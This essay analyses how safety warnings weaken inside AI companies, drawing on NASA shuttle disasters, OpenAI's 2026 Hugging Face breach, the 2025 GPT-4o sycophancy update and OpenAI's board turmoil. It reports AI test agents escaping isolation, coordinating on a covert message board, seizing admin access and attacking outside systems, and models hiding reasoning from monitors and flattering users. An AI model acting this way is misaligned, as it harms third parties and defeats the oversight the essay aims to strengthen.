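Forbidding retaliation deals with only one of these reasons, because a company can't forbid colleagues to find someone tiresome. The study was small, all 40 participants were part-time business students who had volunteered to talk about speaking up, and people who kept quiet once may not do so habitually. The most useful result for an executive may be that 26 of the 34 said their colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean that staff haven't noticed a problem.

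Inconvenience may matter even more than fear. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) examined 9,765 suggestions from employees of a European consumer goods company, where middle managers decided which ones to send up. Having one more manager near the top of a business unit was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer suggestions being passed up. In a follow-up experiment, 60 paid students played middle managers who screened ten ideas at a time, with either one or two superiors above them. One group paid a fine whenever they sent up a bad idea, which stood in for fear of criticism. Another group paid a smaller charge for every idea they sent up, good or bad, which stood in for the trouble of answering questions about something they no longer controlled. Adding a second superior led students who paid the charge to send up about two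 fewer ideas out of ten, compared with a drop of about a tenth of an idea among those who faced the fine.

The result plausibly applies to testers too, although the students were responding to payments that the researchers had chosen, and suggesting better packaging is different from giving a warning. If reporting the log finding takes three meetings and a ten-page form, and nobody replied last time, even a brave tester may not bother.

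Daniel Kokotajlo complained that safety-minded people at OpenAI were being marginalized. The researchers the company dismissed in 2026 believe their firing has discouraged open discussion.

### Summaries that drop the doubt

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon gave the name "uncertainty absorption" to something that happens in every office. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person cannot check it and has to decide how far to trust whoever wrote it. March and Simon were offering a theory, not reporting an experiment, but it is easy to see how it would work on the tester's finding:

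1. The tester writes: "It switched off its log in 4 of 50 runs. We don't know why, and the true rate could be as high as 19 percent."
2. The team lead writes: "Occasional logging failures, cause under investigation."
3. The safety lead writes: "Minor logging issues."
4. The chief executive reads: "No blocking issues."

Each line is a defensible summary of the one before it and nobody has lied, but the chief executive still does not know that the model did anything.

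The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined a slide that engineers presented during Columbia's last flight, when they were trying to work out how badly a piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch. The slide was headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". It mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was an estimated 640 times larger than the objects in the data behind their model. (The correct figure was about 400.) Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested that a better heading would have said the models were irrelevant. The Board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

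Managers had also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the damage, so the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have proved it. Managers should instead have required proof that it was safe. An AI tester is in the same position if a manager refuses the computing time for a thousand more runs and then objects that four cases in fifty runs prove nothing.

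Anthropic published a 186-page analysis that ends in ratings such as "low". A director who reads only the rating cannot tell whether every reviewer agreed or a third of them wanted "moderate". A summary can give executives the conclusion they need and still open with the doubt most likely to change their decision.

### Departments that each hold a piece

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and conducting interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, not knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule as the popular story held. In her account, the way NASA divided its work kept people from seeing what the evidence meant, a problem she called structural secrecy. Specialists know only their own part, official forms record only certain things, and outsiders never receive the information that would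 alarm them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found similar problems 17 years after Challenger. From 2001, NASA no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyse hazards to the Shuttle as a whole, so Boeing analysed only the separate systems. A database of problems listed foam strikes only if someone had formally declared them anomalies, so anyone who searched it for a trend would have found too few strikes, even though nobody had set out to hide them.

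AI companies also divide up knowledge because they fear spies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees on the project could discuss it in shared offices. This may be sensible security, but if o1 had a fault that an engineer outside the project had already seen in another model, that engineer would not hear about it. Dividing safety work among OpenAI's three risk leaders could have a similar effect. The company missed signals before its models broke into Hugging Face.

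### What a chain of hand-offs loses

Suppose a warning has to pass from a tester to a team lead, a safety lead, the head of research and then the chief executive. If it survives each of these four hand-offs intact with probability 0.7, it reaches the chief executive intact with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24. About three in four warnings therefore fail to reach the chief executive intact, even though each person passes most of them on correctly.

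Now let the tester also send the warning to a central safety group that briefs the chief executive directly. This route has two hand-offs and works with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The warning fails to arrive only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.49) = 0.61

The extra route raises the chance from 24 to 61 percent. Improving every hand-off on the original route from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it slightly more, to 66 percent, but four people would have to change their habits.

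The 61 percent depends on the routes being independent. If the same manager handles the warning on both, it must get past that manager and then survive on at least one route's remaining hand-offs, three on the long route and one on the short:

0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.7)] = 0.56

This is only a little worse, but it assumes that the manager treats all warnings alike. Suppose the manager passes on only a fifth of the warnings that would delay their own project. The chance that such a warning arrives drops to 16 percent if the manager is on both routes, but is still 52 percent if the manager is on the long route only. If the manager is on every route, that chance can't exceed the chance that the manager passes the warning on, however many routes the company adds.

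At the time of the Columbia accident, one NASA official held four safety roles across the Johnson Space Center, the Shuttle programme and headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that he was therefore expected to assess his own activities independently. On an organisation chart, his roles looked like several checks. At OpenAI, the three research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, so a tester who tells two of them may still have only one route to Sam Altman.

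Nobody has measured the real probabilities at an AI company, though an internal auditor who traced a sample of test results could estimate them.

### What filtering costs

A chief executive who received every concern would be no better informed. NASA recorded 5,396 hazards in its list of critical items for the Shuttle. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those that could destroy the Shuttle, meaning that it had agreed to fly with them. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the system exceedingly difficult to manage.

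At a hypothetical AI company, staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, ten of them grave. Three managers screen the concerns in turn, and each passes on 90 percent of the grave ones they receive and 20 percent of the rest.

| Stage | Grave | Other | Total | Share that are grave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised by staff | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After one screening | 9 | 198 | 207 | 4% |
| After two screenings | 8.1 | 39.6 | about 48 | 17% |
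| After three screenings | 7.3 | 7.9 | about 15 | 48% |

The chief executive gets about 15 concerns, and nearly half of them are grave. This filtering is excellent, but it still loses about three grave warnings a year. If one of the three leads to a disaster, investigators will find that a manager rejected it and will probably ask how anyone could have been so blind, even though the manager had correctly rejected hundreds of other concerns.

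The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described this trade-off in 1986, as Reitzig and Maciejovsky explain. An organisation turns down more good projects when several managers in a row must approve them, and accepts more bad ones when any one of several managers can. Sah and Stiglitz also expected middle managers to send more projects up when they had more superiors, because someone else would recheck their choices. In the consumer goods company, middle managers with more superiors sent fewer up.

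More false alarms are usually worth accepting when the danger is grave. If the company in the example removed the third screening, the chief executive would get 48 concerns a year, or about one a week, and miss two grave ones instead of three. Alternatively, someone could recheck rejected concerns, preferably near the top, where more of them are grave. Roughly one in 40 of the concerns the third manager rejects is grave, compared with one in 793 for the first manager. The third manager rejects only about 32, which an independent reader could get through in a day or two.

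In practice, all three managers and the second reader may dismiss an unfamiliar kind of danger as trivial, because they all learned the same idea of what a serious problem looks like.

### How far the comparison with NASA holds

Ullian counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights, which gave Feynman a record to check NASA's estimate against. There is no comparable record of superintelligent AI escaping control, so nobody can check Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent the same way. If an executive's estimate is far below a safety researcher's, we can't conclude from the NASA case that the executive is wrong.

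Specific findings are different, because a company can create its own record. It can rerun the log test 5,000 times over a weekend, which NASA could never have done with a launch. But an AI model, unlike an O-ring, may behave differently when it is being watched. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. In that case testers may never see the problem, and changing who they report to would not fix that.

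AI staff also disagree about whether the control problem can be fixed, so a chief executive cannot simply defer to them. NASA's engineers disagreed too, as the estimates for the main engines show, but they had years of test data to argue over.

Many AI executives are researchers themselves. Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan could read the tester's logs unaided, and if Samuel Marks is right about Anthropic, its senior people are more worried than the rest of its staff, the reverse of what Feynman found. But technical training protects only partly against warnings weakening. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold. A senior executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering had understood the engineers' case well enough to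 support it earlier that evening, but he then voted to launch.

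## Checking the route against two failures at OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely follow a warning through an AI company, because companies seldom publish who knew what and when. OpenAI has come close twice, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and after it released a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Both incidents suit the same method:

1. List every person or team that had a piece of the information, with the date and a document that proves it.
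2. Write down what they understood at the time, and keep it apart from what investigators learned later.
3. Find a decision that would probably have gone differently if the person making it had known.
4. Find who already knew by then. The hand-off that failed lies somewhere between them and the person who decided.

The hard part is separating early impressions from later knowledge. People who know how events turned out tend to remember the first signs as clearer than they were, so notes from the time are much better evidence than interviews.

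### Six weeks before the Hugging Face breach

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Who at OpenAI | What they knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | An unnamed internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
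| June 27 | On-call responders | Traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test could go on |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders and their leaders | Found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and repaired it. The leaders did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | Not stated | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
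| July 11–13 | Nobody | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| July 17 | Not stated | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack it had disclosed the day before affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Security responders | Received a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Security responders | Connected OpenAI's own models to the attack and blocked the test completely |

The agents began leaving each other messages on May 12, two weeks before any employee noticed. On July 6, about 41 days after an employee first noticed, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the messages.

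Accounts differ on the dates. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16, whereas OpenAI's later report and Fortune (2026) give July 17. The one-day difference doesn't affect the verdict, but another discrepancy does. Drawing on Reuters, The Decoder dated the first escape attempts to July 9 and counted at least a week between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realising what had happened. Measured from the May sighting, the delay was 55 days. An investigator should treat the delay in the first published timeline of any incident as a minimum.

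OpenAI's sentence about June 27 is ambiguous. The responders may have understood that day that agents were talking to each other. Or they may only have traced the alert to a particular test, with investigators adding the detail about the message board in August. Axios takes the first reading in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If that is right, two groups knew before July 6, but neither group's knowledge reached the leaders. The responders' notes from June 27 would show which reading is correct.

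The restart on July 7 was probably the decision that mattered most. The July repair happened to wipe the message board, but by July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board. Leaders who knew that the agents shared their discoveries would have had good reason to expect this, because closing one hole does little when any agent that finds another tells the rest. They might still have restarted the tests, since they went ahead even though they knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

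The leaders in question ran incident detection and response. OpenAI's report doesn't cover what chief executive Sam Altman or the heads of research knew on July 6, so it isn't proof either way of whether Altman was aware.

### Why the sighting went no further

OpenAI has not publicly explained why the May team's observation did not reach the security leaders. It limited its technical report to technical lessons and wrote that it was separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI says they examined the models' behaviour rather than the managers'.

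The May team had also seen forbidden internet access, which a security engineer could find worrying without a theory of AI behaviour. Perhaps nobody saw the wider implications, which OpenAI wrote were not yet understood in early July. One early message read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", which looks more like a curiosity than the start of a break-in.

Perhaps no rule required the team to tell anyone. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, but it is only now adding a protocol for misalignment, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that must be escalated. OpenAI probably wouldn't need to write that rule if it already had a clear one.

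It may also be that no team owned the problem. The messages first appeared during training, which the research staff handle, but the alerts went to security. In July the responders found and fixed a familiar kind of problem, an intruder with administrator rights. OpenAI has since conceded that what agents do may not fit neatly into its safety or security categories, and it promises "clear visibility and ownership".

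A director could tell these explanations apart by spending an afternoon reading the May team's messages. If team members wrote that what they saw was "odd but harmless", they missed its meaning. If they asked each other whom to tell and got no answer, there was no rule for reporting it. If they reported it, but research and security each assumed the other was handling it, nobody was responsible for it. If someone replied that the test had to finish by Friday, the schedule was the problem.

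### What staff had already told executives

The release schedule is a serious possible explanation, because top executives had cited it months before the breach. Two employees had emailed them that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

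A fuller Chinese-language account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns repeatedly over several months and thought the company ignored them or moved too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved. If so, someone tracing a security warning at OpenAI should check whether Brockman received it before checking whether Altman did.

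Outside researchers had similar trouble. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from one of Anthropic's models. OpenAI at first questioned its methods, and Stuckey disparaged the researchers in a shared chat channel, then later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw through OpenAI's official reporting programme, and nothing happened until its analyst Patrick Wardle wrote to Stuckey and to a friend at the company. Both replied promptly, so they were evidently willing to listen, but the official channel hadn't got the report to them.

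Employees took security worries to OpenAI's top leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people told Reuters. Some left those conversations thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). The worries were mostly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, which is a different danger from models getting out.

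OpenAI has responded by appealing to hindsight. Stuckey wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that what to do differently is obvious afterwards. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a franker summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" and admitted that weaknesses in escalation had contributed to the incident. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI takes every security concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognises that it must improve faster.

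The June responders saw one alert among many, so they can fairly say the problem was clear only in hindsight. That is a poor defence for the executives who read the emails, because the two employees had described the weakness in advance. Still, a fair judgment of the executives depends on how many other warnings they received that spring and how many came to nothing, since it is easy after a disaster to find two employees who turned out to be right.

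The emails also make the breach harder to classify. The security leaders did not know about the message board, which was a gap in awareness. But executives had heard that monitoring was weak and chose speed. That was a gap in belief if they thought the monitoring was good enough, and a gap in action if they didn't. Their choice may also be part of the reason the security leaders did not know. OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the tests in which the breach happened, and a company that watches its tests less closely finds less to escalate.

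### What the new escalation rules fix

OpenAI is making three main reforms. It is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. Its monitoring system is supposed to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The company is also specifying who must respond to an incident, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

A second half-hour applies to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any time of day. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is the best of the changes because someone now has to show that it is safe to continue. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Columbia's engineers wanted their managers to carry the same burden of proof.

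How well the new rule works depends largely on what counts as a "false positive". The June responders correctly traced their alert to a test. Under the new rule, a tired engineer could still easily count such an alert as a false alarm, even though the alarm was real and the test was the danger. OpenAI should define a false positive as an alert about something that did not happen, so that identifying an alert's source is not enough to dismiss it.

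The number of alerts matters as well. Suppose the monitors page staff ten times a day by mistake and once a month for a real danger. Responders would see about 300 false alarms for every true one. Even if they cleared eight out of ten false alarms within half an hour, they would still have to pause work unnecessarily twice a day. Engineers with a deadline would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor, and some of those requests would be reasonable.

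OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough warning, but the estimate may be too optimistic. OpenAI studied this incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor tends to do well on the case its builders learned from. The monitors may also catch less in newer models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own researchers and outside experts had warned that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

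That same month, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review then found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, according to 凤凰网. The company paused training and began a broad review, so this time detecting a problem did lead to action. But an escalation rule only helps with events that a person or monitor has detected.

People also made the May sighting, but the half-hour limits cover automated alerts. OpenAI says its protocol will handle what employees notice too, but its published rules don't specify who must respond to an employee's report or by when. In August, OpenAI described much of the plan as work still to be done. It had yet to clarify decision rights and did not name the people who would hold them. A regulator should ask for the finished list of names and call someone on it on a weekend to check that they can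 be reached.

### The flattering update of April 2025

A year earlier, the warning had reached the people who needed it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. People posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas. OpenAI worried that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. On April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

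*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains what went wrong with OpenAI's update. Before release, the update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked with the model at length thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

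*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times (November 2025), adds that users had preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The team in charge of the model's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with extravagant language. Employees set up a chat channel about the problem. So at least some testers could describe what was wrong in more detail than "slightly off", which sounds like the kind of summary that weakens a warning.

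The favourable numbers deserved less weight than they got, because people like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes this weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. The company then judged the result partly by whether users liked it, so the trial was likely to reward the fault that the training had introduced.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that before the trial there is a 20 percent chance that an update is too flattering. A flattering update wins a user trial 90 percent of the time, and a sound one 60 percent. After a win, the chance that the update is too flattering is

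0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

so the good result should make the company slightly more suspicious of flattery. Now suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about 70 percent of flattering updates and 20 percent of sound ones, and that they feel uneasy about this one. The chance rises to about 57 percent. An executive who treated the trial as a reason to discount the testers would have had it backwards.

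OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an extra trial phase with volunteers, and explicit approval of the model's behaviour before each launch. Blocking a launch on a hunch is much harder than running tests, because in a large company somebody feels uneasy about nearly every launch. OpenAI could ask its testers to score their unease from 1 to 5 before each release and keep the scores to learn whose hunches come true, though this would be slow with only a few big releases a year.

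### Two gaps that need different repairs

The GPT-4o release was mainly a gap in belief. The people who approved it had heard the testers' concerns but thought the other evidence was stronger. It could instead have been a gap in action, if they accepted that the model flattered people but wanted the extra daily visits anyway. OpenAI's account supports the first reading, and the Times' detail about returning users makes the second at least plausible. Minutes of the launch decision would show whether anyone acknowledged the flattery and argued that the benefits outweighed it.

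A pager would not have helped in April 2025, because the people deciding already knew about the unease. A right to block launches on a hunch would have made no difference in May 2026, since OpenAI meant the model that drove most of the breach only for internal research. For the same reason, the launch reviews that OpenAI had strengthened after GPT-4o did not prompt anyone to ask the May team what they had seen.

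Outsiders played a large part in exposing both failures. ChatGPT's users spotted the flattery within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, although OpenAI's later alert came from its own monitoring. Internal models have no customers to complain about them, which is a good reason to demand stricter escalation for them than for released products. Companies have tended to do the reverse. OpenAI's protections for customers were stronger than those on its internal tests, partly for the sensible reason that safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

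### What OpenAI's failures can prove about other companies

These two failures show that a leading company with a written safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group and staff on call can leave its security leaders uninformed for six weeks, and can overrule testers who turn out to be right. We can't tell from them how often this happens, even at OpenAI, because nobody has published a list of the warnings that reached leaders as they should, or of the launches where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong.

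They also can't show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's systems broke into organisations, or tried to, in about a dozen known incidents, more than any other company's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blamed poor security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems without the company knowing. The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard a company looks for them and how much it admits. If regulators punish the company with the most known incidents, companies will learn to record fewer.

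OpenAI has been unusually open about these two cases. Few companies would publish both the date an employee first saw the problem and a later date when security leaders still hadn't heard about it. But OpenAI was under some pressure to disclose the breach. Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, and attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. A similar lapse without an outside victim might never have become public.

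The openness may not last, either. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact for the breach inquiry, and Mikita Balesni, who also worked on it. Korbak and others wrote that their former colleagues can no longer tell what conduct might get them dismissed.

The two OpenAI cases are most useful for suggesting questions to ask the other companies. A regulator could ask Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for five dates for each incident they have disclosed: when any employee first saw a sign of it, when the head of security and the chief executive each learned of that sign, when the company stopped the activity, and when it told those affected. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's report gives the dates when an employee first saw a sign, when the company stopped the activity, and when it told those affected. It gives only a date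 by which the head of security had not yet heard, and no date for Altman.

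## What boards are told

A chief executive can know everything the test team knows and still leave the board uninformed, because directors work part-time and mostly learn what the chief executive chooses to report. This is a serious weakness when the chief executive is the concern. An investigator who has established what the chief executive knew therefore also has to find out what the directors knew.

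The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week. In 2026, most of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### What OpenAI's directors found out late

In 2022, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. Altman sat on the board with two other executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors included Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

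Disagreements over access to the board went back years. In late 2020, shortly before leaving to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei told Altman he would stay only if he could report directly to the board, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Altman had earlier accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which both denied.

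Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* quotes Toner saying in a 2024 interview that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when it came out in November 2022. She must have meant the outside directors, since the other three ran the company. The Daily Journal reported that Toner repeated the claim under oath and added that she was used to the board not being told things. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's.

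Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and did not expect it to become so popular. This is a fair excuse for one launch, since few companies tell their directors about a demo, but it doesn't explain why Toner was used to hearing nothing.

The directors also received wrong information about safety reviews. OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint staff committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4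 in India without the committee's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed in 2024 that small trials of its Bing search engine had used an early version of the model before the review.

Since Microsoft ran the India test, OpenAI may not have broken any of its own rules. But directors who didn't know that the joint arrangement had failed could not ask for it to be improved.

The outside directors were also surprised that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up, that he had no financial interest in it, and that the arrangement was temporary.

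A dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, followed in 2023. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She asked the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

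Accounts differ on whether the model then went through the review. The news digest TokenFeed says that Murati made sure it did. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at trial that OpenAI released the model without a review. A director in 2023 could probably have settled both questions in a morning by asking for the safety committee's minutes and whatever Kwon had written to Altman.

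Altman denied in court that the board had dismissed him for lying, and he instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

### A 52-page memo and a rushed decision

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes him as collecting evidence during that year. In a deposition the previous October (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he had rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in 2023, and by autumn Sutskever and the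 three remaining outside directors held four of the board's six seats.

One board member had serious doubts about the chief executive, but the outside directors apparently did not hear them in full until the autumn of 2023. An executive who sits on the board can tell the outside directors a great deal, but works for the person they are supposed to supervise.

Toner said that two executives began confiding in the outside directors that October, which they had not felt comfortable doing before. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever sent the three directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

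Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever, he conceded that he had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. The memo also stated that a previous employer had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

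A warning usually weakens as it passes from person to person, but it can also start to sound more certain than it is. Lightcap's remark reached the directors through two other people, stated without qualification in a memo by Sutskever, the chief scientist. The memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, but Sutskever does not know whether anyone did.

The directors talked for several weeks but told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner said Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. On November 17, they dismissed him and removed Brockman from the board. Murati, who became interim chief executive, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared the company would fall apart.

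Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Over the weekend, the directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and it did not happen.

More than 95 percent of employees asked for Altman's return and the directors' resignation. Toner thinks some feared retaliation, some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and many believed the company would otherwise collapse. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, so at least one director had badly misjudged the workforce too. Altman agreed to return on condition that a new board replaced the old one, although D'Angelo kept his seat. In a 2024 podcast, Altman acknowledged that the board had the legal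 power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure.

### What the investigation and the trial settled

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It attributed the decision to remove him to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

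OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, cited that last finding when he replied to Toner's interview in 2024. But Toner had said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so that it could not tell how well they worked. She was not complaining that a particular model was dangerous. Inaccurate information of that kind can cause a breakdown in trust, so a regulator should not take WilmerHale's finding to mean that the board was well informed about safety. The published summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied.

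The trial did not settle that question either, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The sworn testimony is still good evidence, though every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over Altman's dismissal and have reason to justify it. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was saying. Murati and Sutskever are more persuasive because they had less to gain. Murati had wanted Altman to stay, and Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But Sutskever's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo doesn't corroborate Murati's, because he knew only what she had told him.

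The evidence makes it very likely that the outside directors lacked accurate information about safety reviews. It is less certain that Altman meant to mislead them. His intent matters a great deal in deciding whether he should have kept his job, but directors with the wrong facts about a safety review cannot supervise it, whatever he intended.

### What OpenAI's directors are entitled to see now

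A month after Altman's return, OpenAI adopted a safety framework. Under it, testers would report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, which would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board, and the board could reverse a release decision, according to a Bloomberg report republished by The Edge Singapore.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) followed in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman led it at first but left that September, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

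Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business, OpenAI Group, has been a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for a year beforehand and obtained several commitments. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair may not sit on the Group's board but can attend that board's meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether they do, because a director who wants to release a model can nearly always argue that doing so serves the mission.

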